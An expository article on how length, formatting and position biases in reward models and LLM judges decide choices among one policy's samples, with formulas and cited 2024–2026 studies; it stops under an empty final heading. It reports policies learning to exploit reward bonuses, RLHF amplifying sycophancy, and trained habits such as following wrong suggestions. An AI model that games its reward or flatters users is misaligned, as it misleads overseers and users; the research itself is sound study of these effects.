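# How Small Judge Biases Decide Between Answers from the Same Language Model

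## How judges choose between answers in evaluation and in training

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one of them, so ten answers to the same question usually differ in wording and length, and sometimes in correctness. Developers draw several answers, use an automatic scorer to pick the better ones, and then either show a user the best one or train the model to produce more answers like it. People can also compare answers, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs far more comparisons than they can supply.

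The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The model in training is the *policy*, each answer it gives to a prompt is a *sample*, and the automatic scorer is the *judge*. The judge is usually either a reward model or an ordinary language model. A reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. An ordinary language model can be asked which answer is better or what grade an answer deserves. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this second method, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched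 human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Some of the remaining disagreements come from judge bias. The *quality* of an answer is how good it is by the standard the judge ought to apply, and a *judge bias* is the part of the judge's score that depends systematically on something else. The best-known example is length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original, which doubled the number of items. Of the three judges they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version as better in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Formatting is the other common example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation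 marks and bold text, none of which makes an answer more correct.

### What goes into a score

The judge's score s for an answer can stand as a sum:

s = q + b + ε

Here q is quality, b is bias, and ε is random noise, the part of the score that would change if the same judge scored the same answer again. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same decomposition.

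A judge can have a lot of bias and almost no noise. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena again. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On about 500 of the comparisons, they ran every judge three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison, but it agreed only weakly with the human votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that gap comes from the voters, since each comparison has only one person's vote. Rerunning this judge and averaging the results would not have closed any of the gap.

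A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score on every run. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, below the wrong answer Jack Sock at −18.8. Because the 18-point gap between the two correct answers is the same on every run, a policy trained on these scores can learn it.

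Choosing between two answers takes only the difference of their scores:

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

A judge's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding five points to every score changes no choices. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Adding a constant to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. A bias therefore affects the choice only if it changes the difference between the scores. For example, a preference for longer answers, however strong, has no effect on the choice between two equally long answers.

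*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the correct word added 0.01 and the extra clause added 0.19. On a Bradley–Terry scale, the third answer's lead of 0.18 over the correct one would mean only a 54% chance of being preferred, but a rule that keeps the highest-scoring answer would choose the wrong one every time.

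The cat example also shows that the sum is a simplification. The difference between right and wrong is not small here, but the reward model barely responded to it. More detailed models multiply quality by a factor for how strongly a given judge responds to it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates such a factor for every judge on a panel, along with terms for the judge's general leaning and for effects such as the order of the answers. It uses the panel's consensus as the quality term because it has no ground truth. If q is measured in the judge's own points, it already includes this factor, so differences in q are small for a judge that responds weakly to quality.

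### Comparing models

Judges were first widely used for evaluation, to decide which of several models is better. Han and Kim's study is typical. It compares nine systems in 33 pairings, with about 120 prompts per pairing, and uses a Bradley–Terry fit to combine the verdicts into one ranking. No single verdict affects the ranking much. Suppose that one model's answers are better by half a point on average, and that the judge's preference for length shifts each comparison by a full point toward the longer answer. Many verdicts will be wrong, but if neither model is generally wordier, the shifts largely cancel over enough prompts and the half-point difference remains.

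Errors on single verdicts mostly cancelled out for two of the five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite. Their kappas on single verdicts were only 0.27 and 0.30, but they ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna, however, reached a tau of only 0.17 and favored Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did. Adding prompts does not remove a bias that affects the same system every time. Using a panel of judges does not remove it either if they all share the bias. In the variance model of *CyclicJudge* (2026), any bias common to the whole panel becomes part of the evaluated model's average score.

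### Choosing among one model's answers

In training, the judge scores competing answers from the same policy to the same prompt. Developers use these scores in several ways, three of which cover most current practice.

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the judge scores n samples for a prompt and keeps the top one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 samples per prompt, and counted each one's top pick as the policy's actual answer. Best-of-n alone doesn't change the policy. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winners, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, and the judge's choices affect the model itself. One variant pools the answers from all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In Lambert's example with five prompts, that rule takes two answers from one prompt and none from another. Differences between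 prompts then matter again, and a judge that scores one topic generously will over-represent it in the training set.

A judge builds a preference pair by comparing two sampled answers and marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair then becomes a training example. Developers can fit a new reward model to such pairs, or they can skip that step and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Either way, a plain pair records which answer won but not by how much.

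Reinforcement learning on groups of samples uses the scores themselves. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy produces several answers to a prompt, and the training algorithm compares each answer's score with the rest of the group, making the better-scoring answers more probable and the others less so. It also rescales the scores within each group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight. The judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria for that prompt, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group, whether the answers are good or bad.

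When Zhang and colleagues had the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, ties between answers became rarer in all eight of their settings, and the resulting policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. The ratings were not always more accurate. Accuracy fell with the stronger of the two judges, although the gains in training were most consistent with that judge. So a finer scale gives training more differences between answers, and the policy will learn from them whether or not they reflect quality.

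### What a policy can learn from a judge's errors

In a ranking, a judge's errors tend to cancel over many prompts. In training, random errors mostly cancel too, but bias can accumulate because a single policy produces all the answers. If the longer sample wins slightly more often on prompt after prompt, each of those wins pushes the policy toward longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training against a reward model, greatly amplifies a slight tilt toward long answers already present in the preference data.

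For that to happen, the bias has to favor some property of the answer that the policy can produce more of. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. They added 0.5 to a clean judge score whenever an answer showed one particular feature: certain words, a certain output format, a blessing, or praise of itself. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the policy came to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478, and the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two it did not, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn that it raised the score. If they are right, a bias that is the same for every sampled answer is harmless, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the differences between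 them. However, 0.5 is a large bonus, given that they counted any clean score above 0.5 as success, so the experiment is better evidence that policies find biases than that small biases are enough.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended increase in creature metaphors in its models to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality. An audit compared outputs for the same problem and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Goblins also appeared in responses to users who had never selected the Nerdy personality.

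Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor whichever answer comes first (or second). Zheng and colleagues measured it by showing judges pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, with each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Han and Kim's 2026 judges were consistent for 79% to 89% of pairs, but those answers came from different systems, which usually makes them easier to tell apart.

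A position effect, however large, is not a property of the answer, so a policy cannot benefit from it by changing what it writes. It is also easy to remove by averaging over both orders. If first place is worth d points, the measured gap between answers 1 and 2 is d too high in one order and d too low in the other, so the average is right. Many pipelines use one of two cruder methods that Zheng and colleagues recommended. They declare a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders and otherwise call a tie, or they randomize the order and rely on the effect averaging out over many comparisons. Reward models typically score each answer separately, which avoids the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) leaves them out of its comparison partly for that reason, since five of its nine bias tests reorder the answers or refer to them by label. None of these methods removes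 length bias, because an answer's length does not depend on its position.

Whether a judge's bias toward features such as length or formatting changes its choice depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality. Liu and colleagues note that benchmarks for reward models have often taken the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, because such pairs are easy to make. The quality gap is then likely to be wide, so a modest bias seldom reverses the choice. Two samples from one policy draw on the same knowledge and skill, so they should be closer in quality, but nothing obvious makes their length or formatting equally similar. The claim to test is that, in moving from answers by different models to samples from a single policy, differences in quality shrink more than the differences that trigger bias, so a bias too weak to change a ranking of models can still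 decide which sample wins.

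## How the ratio of bias differences to quality differences decides a choice

When one policy generates many samples for the same prompt, their quality varies around an average with standard deviation σ_q. The judge's bias also varies, with standard deviation σ_b, because some samples are longer or have more headings than others. These standard deviations are the within-prompt spreads of quality and bias. The averages cancel out when two samples are compared, so how often bias decides the choice depends on the bias-to-quality ratio, σ_b/σ_q.

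In the simplest case, quality and bias are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the judge has no random noise. Real judges break all of these assumptions, but the effect of each one is easier to see after the simple case.

### Two samples

The judge prefers the sample with the larger sum of quality and bias, q + b. A flip is a verdict in which bias makes the judge prefer the worse sample. This happens only when the bias difference favors the worse sample and is larger than the quality difference.

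The difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √2·σ. The quality difference between two samples therefore has standard deviation √2·σ_q, and the bias difference has standard deviation √2·σ_b. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives two standard normal variables, x for quality and y for bias, and the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

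Suppose sample 1 is the better one, so that x is positive. The judge chooses wrongly if σ_q·x + σ_b·y is negative, which means that y is below −(σ_q/σ_b)·x. On a graph, these points fill a wedge between the lower half of the vertical axis and a line that slopes down from the origin. The angle of the wedge is arctan(σ_b/σ_q). If sample 2 is better, the wrong choices fill an identical wedge on the opposite side. The two wedges take up 2·arctan(σ_b/σ_q) out of the full circle's 2π, so

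chance of a flip = arctan(σ_b/σ_q) / π

When the spread of bias differences is 0.1 times the spread of quality differences, bias flips the judge's choice in about 3% of pairs, and this rises to 25% when the spreads are equal. As the ratio grows further, the chance of a flip approaches 50%, where the choice is unrelated to quality.

### The best of n samples

The winner of a best-of-n selection usually has an above-average score, and some of that excess is quality and the rest is bias. The best prediction of a sample's quality from its score is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of q and s divided by the variance of s. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Because b is independent of q, that covariance is just σ_q², so the slope is σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_b²). The remainder is the share of selection that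 goes to bias:

bias share = σ_b² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

The winner's score exceeds the average by m_n·√(σ_q² + σ_b²) in expectation, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two samples, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16. Multiplying by the quality share gives

quality gain = m_n · σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_b²)

The bias gain, which is how far the winner's bias exceeds the average, has the same formula as the quality gain, but with σ_b² in the numerator. The ratio of the bias gain to the quality gain is therefore σ_b²/σ_q² for any n. For example, going from 16 samples to 100 raises m_n from 1.77 to 2.51, which increases both gains by 42%.

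In this example, σ_b stays at 0.2 points on the judge's scale and only the quality spread changes. The last three columns are for the best of 16 samples.

| σ_q | Chance of a flip | Bias share | Quality gain | Quality gain with no bias | Bias gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6% | 4% | 1.73 | 1.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The judge's preference is equally strong in every row. The bias hardly matters when the answers differ widely in quality, as answers from strong and weak models might. When they differ only half as much in quality as in bias, bias accounts for four fifths of the selection. The bias gain more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom because the differences in quality shrink.

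From the second row to the third, the winner's lead in score falls by only about a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.39, while the quality gain falls by more than two thirds, so the scores alone don't reveal the problem. The spread of the scores matters in training too, because Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy trained by following the gradient of the reward learns slowly when the variance of the reward is low, however accurate the reward model is. This variance is half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two samples, which is σ_q² + σ_b² in the notation used here. A wide spread of bias therefore speeds up training just as a wide spread of quality does, and in the third row bias accounts for 80% of the variance.

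The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation of the same form, in which the reward rises in proportion to its standard deviation within each group of samples. After the model's developers fitted the equation's constant on a single run, the equation's predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains in the individual parts of the reward.

In any single choice, though, bias reduces quality only slightly. In the table, it lowers the quality gain by less than 0.05 points in the first row and by about 0.10 in each of the others. As σ_q approaches zero, so does this loss, because the samples become about equally good. A narrow quality spread is therefore a minor problem for a developer who only wants to show users the best of 16 answers. It is a larger problem in training, because the bias gain accumulates from one round to the next.

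Judge noise with standard deviation σ_ε adds σ_ε² to the sum σ_q² + σ_b² in the denominators, and the chance of a wrong choice becomes arctan(√(σ_b² + σ_ε²)/σ_q)/π. With all three standard deviations at 0.2, the judge chooses wrongly in 30% of pairs instead of 25%, and the quality gain from 16 samples falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The bias gain falls by the same proportion. Averaging repeated scores undoes this loss, but it raises the quality and bias gains by the same proportion.

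### Range restriction

Psychologists call a similar effect in testing "range restriction". An admissions test may predict grades fairly well across all applicants but poorly among the students a university admits, because the admitted students are more alike in what the test measures, while everything else that affects their grades varies as much as before.

For a judge without noise, the correlation between score and quality is σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_b²), the square root of the quality share. In the three rows of the table it is 0.98, 0.71 and 0.45. More generally, suppose that a judge's scores have correlation R with quality in some broad collection of answers, and that in a narrower collection the quality spread is only a fraction u of what it was. If the spread of bias stays the same, the correlation becomes

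r = u·R / √(u²R² + 1 − R²)

If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality across many models' answers, that correlation would drop to 0.37 among samples whose quality spread is 30% as wide, and the judge would pick the worse answer in 38% of pairs instead of 20%. A judge's correlation on a benchmark therefore depends on how much the benchmark's answers vary in quality, and it doesn't carry over to samples from one policy unless their quality spread is similar.

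The judge's lower reliability within one model depends largely on the spread of bias, σ_b, staying the same. If σ_b shrank in proportion to the spread of quality, σ_q, the judge would be as reliable within one model as between models.

### A fixed bonus for one feature

Many biases look less like a bell curve than like a bonus for something that an answer either has or lacks, such as a closing summary. Suppose the judge adds α points for the feature, and a fraction p of the policy's samples have it. The bias is then α or zero, and its spread is

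σ_b = α·√(p(1 − p))

The spread from the bonus is largest, at α/2, when half the samples have the feature. If all or none of them have it, the spread is zero and the bonus has no effect on the choice, however large it is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how often features appear in the responses of a small model partway through reinforcement learning. A closing summary appeared in 39% of responses and a list of external resources in 3%. If the judge gave both features the same bonus, the standard deviation of the bonus across responses would be nearly three times as large for summaries as for resource lists.

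For a yes-or-no feature, the arctan formula is only an approximation, but the flip rate is easy to calculate exactly. The bonus can change the choice only when exactly one of the two samples has the feature, which happens in 2p(1 − p) of pairs. In half of those, on average, that sample is already the better one, so the bonus can flip at most p(1 − p) of all pairs, which is never more than 25%. With α at 0.5 and σ_q at 0.2, the flip rate is 23% if half the samples have the feature and below 1% if only 1% of them do.

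The product p(1 − p) also appears when the policy trains against a reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that the rate of agreement, p, changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, with high rewards weighted more heavily. If a policy almost always corrects the user, p is close to zero, so agreement barely increases even if the reward model strongly favors it.

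By the same arithmetic, the feature's rarity could explain why Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation in the two runs. If 1% of samples have the feature, 92% of groups of eight contain no sample with it, and the bonus has no effect on training in those groups. Once a feature is established, it tends to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when about half of samples have it, and slowly again when nearly all do.

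The size of the bonus can matter less than the formula suggests. When Wang and colleagues varied α between 0.3 and 1.0, one feature, a strict output format, took about 140 training steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence regardless of the bonus. They think this is because the format is hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B got it right in only 66% of trials, against 95% or more for the other three features. Another likely reason is that GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so once the bonus accounts for most of the spread in scores, increasing it further changes little.

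Bonuses for several features don't simply add up, either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted the formatting from 18,537 responses while keeping every other character. Removing headers and bold text lowered the reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, and removing all three lowered it by 0.485. So σ_b has to be calculated from the judge's total bias toward each sample, because adding up separate bonuses can give a badly wrong value.

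### When quality and bias go together

Quality and bias are often correlated. A longer answer may be better because it covers more of the question, or worse because it pads a simple point. Let c be the correlation between q and b across the samples. The variance of the score becomes σ_q² + σ_b² + 2c·σ_q·σ_b, and the quality gain from best-of-n becomes

quality gain = m_n · (σ_q² + c·σ_q·σ_b) / √(σ_q² + σ_b² + 2c·σ_q·σ_b)

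If bias and quality are positively correlated, the bias helps the judge pick good answers. With σ_q at 0.1, σ_b at 0.2 and c at 0.5, the best of 16 samples gains 0.13 points of quality, compared with 0.08 when there is no correlation. If c is −0.5, the gain is zero, and the winner is no better on average than a random sample. When c is below −σ_q/σ_b, the judge picks worse-than-average answers, which can happen only if bias varies more than quality. With σ_q at 1.0 and σ_b still at 0.2, a correlation of −0.5 leaves the gain at 1.73, the same as with no correlation.

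The correlation between a feature and answer quality also affects how soon a policy starts to exploit a bias toward that feature. For each run, Wang and colleagues used the first 60 training steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the rewarded feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common among successful answers. In the two runs that rewarded self-praise, the odds ratios were 0.53 and 0.57, and exploitation began after 478 and 460 steps. In the two runs with odds ratios above 1, it began after 68 and 116 steps. However, there were only six such runs, and the features also differed in how hard they were to produce.

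### Selection as covariance

All the gains from best-of-n have one form. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, such as its quality, its bias or its number of headings. If g and the score s both follow normal distributions (jointly, so that their relationship is a straight line), picking the best of n samples changes the average of g by

m_n · Cov(g, s) / σ_s

where σ_s is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Putting q or b in place of g gives the formulas above, with or without noise or correlation.

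Shapira and colleagues proved an exact version that doesn't assume a bell curve. Let U be the fraction of the policy's samples that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-n changes the average of g by n times the covariance between g and U^(n−1). The exponent gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. With n = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.46 and one at the 80th only 0.04. Selection therefore depends on which features are common among the highest-scoring answers. Under the bell-curve assumption, taking more samples never changes the mixture of quality and bias, but with other distributions it can. If a few of the answers that agree with the user score extremely high, strong selection can increase agreement even though agreeing answers score lower on average.

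Biologists have used a covariance of this kind since 1970, when George Price wrote down what they now call the Price equation. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the other is any change in the trait between parents and offspring. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models, with answers as the population. In place of reproductive success stands the factor w by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, so that

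change in the average of g = Cov(w, g) + average of w·(change in g)

For a property of the text itself, the second part is zero and only selection remains, because a 300-word answer has 300 words whichever version of the model produces it.

The simplest test used GRPO to train a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on quality, but a second trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no answer had it.

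They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In a later test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns nothing extra. The covariance, summed over the training steps, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

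The reward in that experiment had no bias, but a bad habit still spread because it was correlated with correct answers. So if a policy's answers get longer during training, that alone doesn't prove that the judge is biased toward length, because the longer answers may have been better.

Soubki and colleagues calculated w from the model before and after each step, so their equation accounts for changes that have already happened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a covariance to predict changes. They altered how much a reward model rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and resource lists, and then trained from six starting policies, for 54 runs in all. Before any run began, they calculated how each feature covaried with the change in reward across samples for the same prompt. For 20 combinations of feature and alteration, the covariance predicted the same direction of change for all six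 policies, and the direction was right every time. The covariance explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. A forecast based only on the changes in reward for each listed feature explained 50%. The difference was mostly in length, which was not a listed feature but varied with some that were.

Their forecasts of quality became unreliable sooner. They measured how far the trained reward model's scores exceeded those of two stronger reward models, and used the covariance to predict how the alterations would rank by their effect on that gap. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the actual ranking had reversed, although three real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. When they recalculated the covariance partway through training, the incentive left after cutting a feature's reward had sometimes grown or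 changed sign. The spreads and covariances describe only the policy that produced the samples, and training changes that policy.

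## How much quality and style vary between one model's answers

Using the range-restriction formula requires measuring, in real models, how much less quality varies among one policy's samples than among answers from different models. It also requires measuring how much less bias varies, because samples from one policy may also be more alike in length and formatting.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers get the first number by having several models answer several prompts many times each, scoring every answer, and splitting the variance of the scores by its source. Some of the variance comes from the model, because some models write better answers on average, and some comes from the prompt, because some prompts draw better answers than others. A third part, the interaction, comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular prompts. The rest is variation among one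 model's answers to the same prompt. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychometricians used to decide how many raters, test items and occasions a study needed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts it to language models.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind on open-ended writing, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They had 12 models answer 10 prompts 100 times each. Every prompt asked for creative uses for a plastic bottle, but the wording varied, and some prompts added an example, a persona or deliberate typing errors. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average over its ideas. They also counted the ideas in each answer.

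| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

When a judge compares answers to one prompt, the prompt's share of the variance drops out because the prompt's effect is the same for every answer. Differences between models then come from the model and interaction shares, which add up to 53.01% for originality. Samples from one model differ only through the within-model share, which is 10.56%. The standard deviation of originality within one model is therefore about 0.45 times that between the models' averages (the square root of 10.56/53.01). For the number of ideas, the ratio is 0.74.

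Answers from different models differ partly because each is only one sample from its model. With this sampling variation included, two answers from the same model typically differ 0.41 times as much in originality as two answers from different models, and 0.59 times as much in number of ideas.

The number of ideas is a rough stand-in for length, since a longer list makes a longer answer. Suppose a judge's bias follows the number of ideas and the bias-to-quality ratio among answers from different models is 0.5, so bias flips 15% of pairs. Within one model, the spread of quality in this task shrinks to 0.41 of its former size and the spread of bias to 0.59, so the ratio rises to 0.73 and the flip rate to 20%. If only the spread of quality had shrunk, the flip rate would have risen to 28%.

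### The limits of one creative task

The spread between models depends on which models are in the study. On the plainest prompt, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.03 for originality, and the other eleven models averaged between 3.30 and 3.62. The standard deviation of the twelve averages was 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a typical model's samples. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the standard deviation between models falls to 0.09, so models of similar strength differed from one another hardly more than samples from the same model did.

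The score is also an average over a list, which hides much of the variation. On the same prompt, GPT 5.2 listed about 177 ideas per answer and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, while Mistral Nemo listed about 11 and had a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ideas in a list were independent draws, single ideas from one model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points, about twice the spread between the models' averages. Ideas in one list are not fully independent, and some of the variation between single ideas is scorer noise. Even so, a judge choosing between single ideas would probably see a much wider spread of quality than one would expect from the 0.45.

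The scorer may itself be biased toward longer ideas, which got higher originality scores (a correlation of 0.35). When Haase and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, but the reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B moved from sixth place to third. Some of the differences in originality they measured, both within and between models, could therefore be due to length.

All ten prompts were versions of one request, and each model ran at its provider's default settings. Unrelated tasks would probably produce a larger interaction, because models have different strengths, and that would widen the gap between answers from different models.

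### Judge noise in the measured spread

Judge noise adds σ_ε² to the variance of one model's scores, which makes that model's answers look more different than they are. If the judge scores 100 samples from each model, the noise mostly averages out of each model's mean score. The measured ratio of within-model to between-model spread is therefore too high.

Scoring every sample twice solves this. The noise in the two scores is unrelated, so their covariance is σ_q² + σ_b² if quality and bias are independent. If the scores come from different judges, any bias the judges don't share also drops out of the covariance.

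*CyclicJudge* applies this idea with five judges. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, ten times, and every judge scored every answer from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance between samples was 0.266 and the variance of the leftover noise was 1.486. The standard deviation between samples was therefore about 0.52 points, but an estimate taken directly from one judge's scores could have been as high as 1.32. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.80.

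For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between samples was zero. The method subtracts the noise from the total variance and sets negative results to zero. The true variance is probably somewhat higher, because the noise term includes each judge's liking for particular questions. That liking is the same for all ten samples, so it doesn't add to the variance between them, and the method subtracts too much. Scores also can't exceed 10, and one judge gave Gemini's answers an average of 9.88, which left little room for their scores to differ.

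The five models' averages ranged from 7.13 to 8.75, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The pooled standard deviation within a model was 0.34, or 0.48 times as large. That is close to the ratio for originality, although the judges and the task were different. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated ten-turn conversations about mental health, the ratio was 0.26. Each MindEval score covers a whole conversation, which averages out variation as a long list of ideas does.

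These ratios leave out the interaction, so they would understate the gap between models on a single question. But the three strongest models on MT-Bench averaged 8.61, 8.72 and 8.75, and GPT-5.2's own samples varied by more than those averages differed. As with the plastic bottles, much of the spread between models came from a few that were clearly better or worse than the rest.

Answers from one model are also often similar in content. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how close the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 means practically the same and randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Within one model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models it was 0.71 to 0.82, so answers from different models were nearly as alike. In addition, 25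 people compared the two answers in each of a set of pairs, and they often disagreed about which was better. On requests like these, σ_q is hard to measure partly because people don't share one standard of quality.

### Tasks with right and wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, quality is 1 or 0, so the formula for a yes-or-no feature applies, with a bonus of one point for being right. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, σ_q is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when the policy is right half the time and 0.3 when it is right 90% of the time. The maximum for any set of right-or-wrong answers is 0.5, even if they come from different models, so when one model is right about half the time, its answers vary in quality about as much as right-or-wrong answers can.

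A model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on another. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved each of 8,238 mathematics problems in 16 attempts. The average was 28.9%, with a standard deviation of 24.6 percentage points across problems. The overall variance in correctness is 0.289 × 0.711, or 0.205, and differences between problems account for 0.246², or 0.061. The other 0.145, about 70%, is variation between attempts at the same problem. This overstates the usual share, because the researchers excluded many problems that the model never solved or nearly always solved. The model still solved 38.9% of the remaining problems less than a tenth of the time, and a group of answers to one of those would usually contain few correct ones or none.

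A middling success rate can also result from too few attempts. The 2026 paper *It's the Problem, Not the Path* tests this with 148 cases in which the first four attempts were inconclusive. After eight attempts, 55 cases were nearly hopeless and 38 were mostly solvable, but the other 55 still had three to five successes. The last four attempts, which played no part in choosing the cases, gave mixed results in 58% of them.

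One model's answers can vary enough in quality that a perfect judge would improve results considerably by choosing among them. *Verus-SpecGym*, a 2026 benchmark, has models turn programming problems into formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. One model succeeded on about 57% of the 581 problems in each of three runs, but it solved 439 of them (75.6%) at least once. A judge that always recognized a correct specification would therefore raise the model's success rate by about 19 points by choosing among its three samples. Three different models together solved 486 problems, so one model could solve most of what a mixture of models could.

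On easy questions, one model's answers to the same question hardly vary. Messing tested models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, which they answered with about 85% accuracy. Asking each question three times, instead of using the same budget for new questions and wordings, made the accuracy estimate 1.6 to 2.4 times less precise. Messing concludes that the repeats added hardly any information.

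Many practical tasks mix the two kinds of quality. In *Spec2Game*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write small computer games, with three attempts at each task. Each game goes through six checks in a fixed order, from valid code to a clean exit. A game that fails the third check gets at most 7 points out of 100, however good the rest of it is. Of the 630 games in the main comparison, 387 passed all six checks. Two attempts by one model can therefore differ by more than the averages of the best and worst models, which were 77 and 39.

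A wide spread in correctness helps only if the judge can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which the reward model in the Schrödinger's cat example could barely do. When the samples are all correct or all wrong, the judge can't use correctness to choose between them, and differences in style can matter much more.

### Length and formatting across one model's samples

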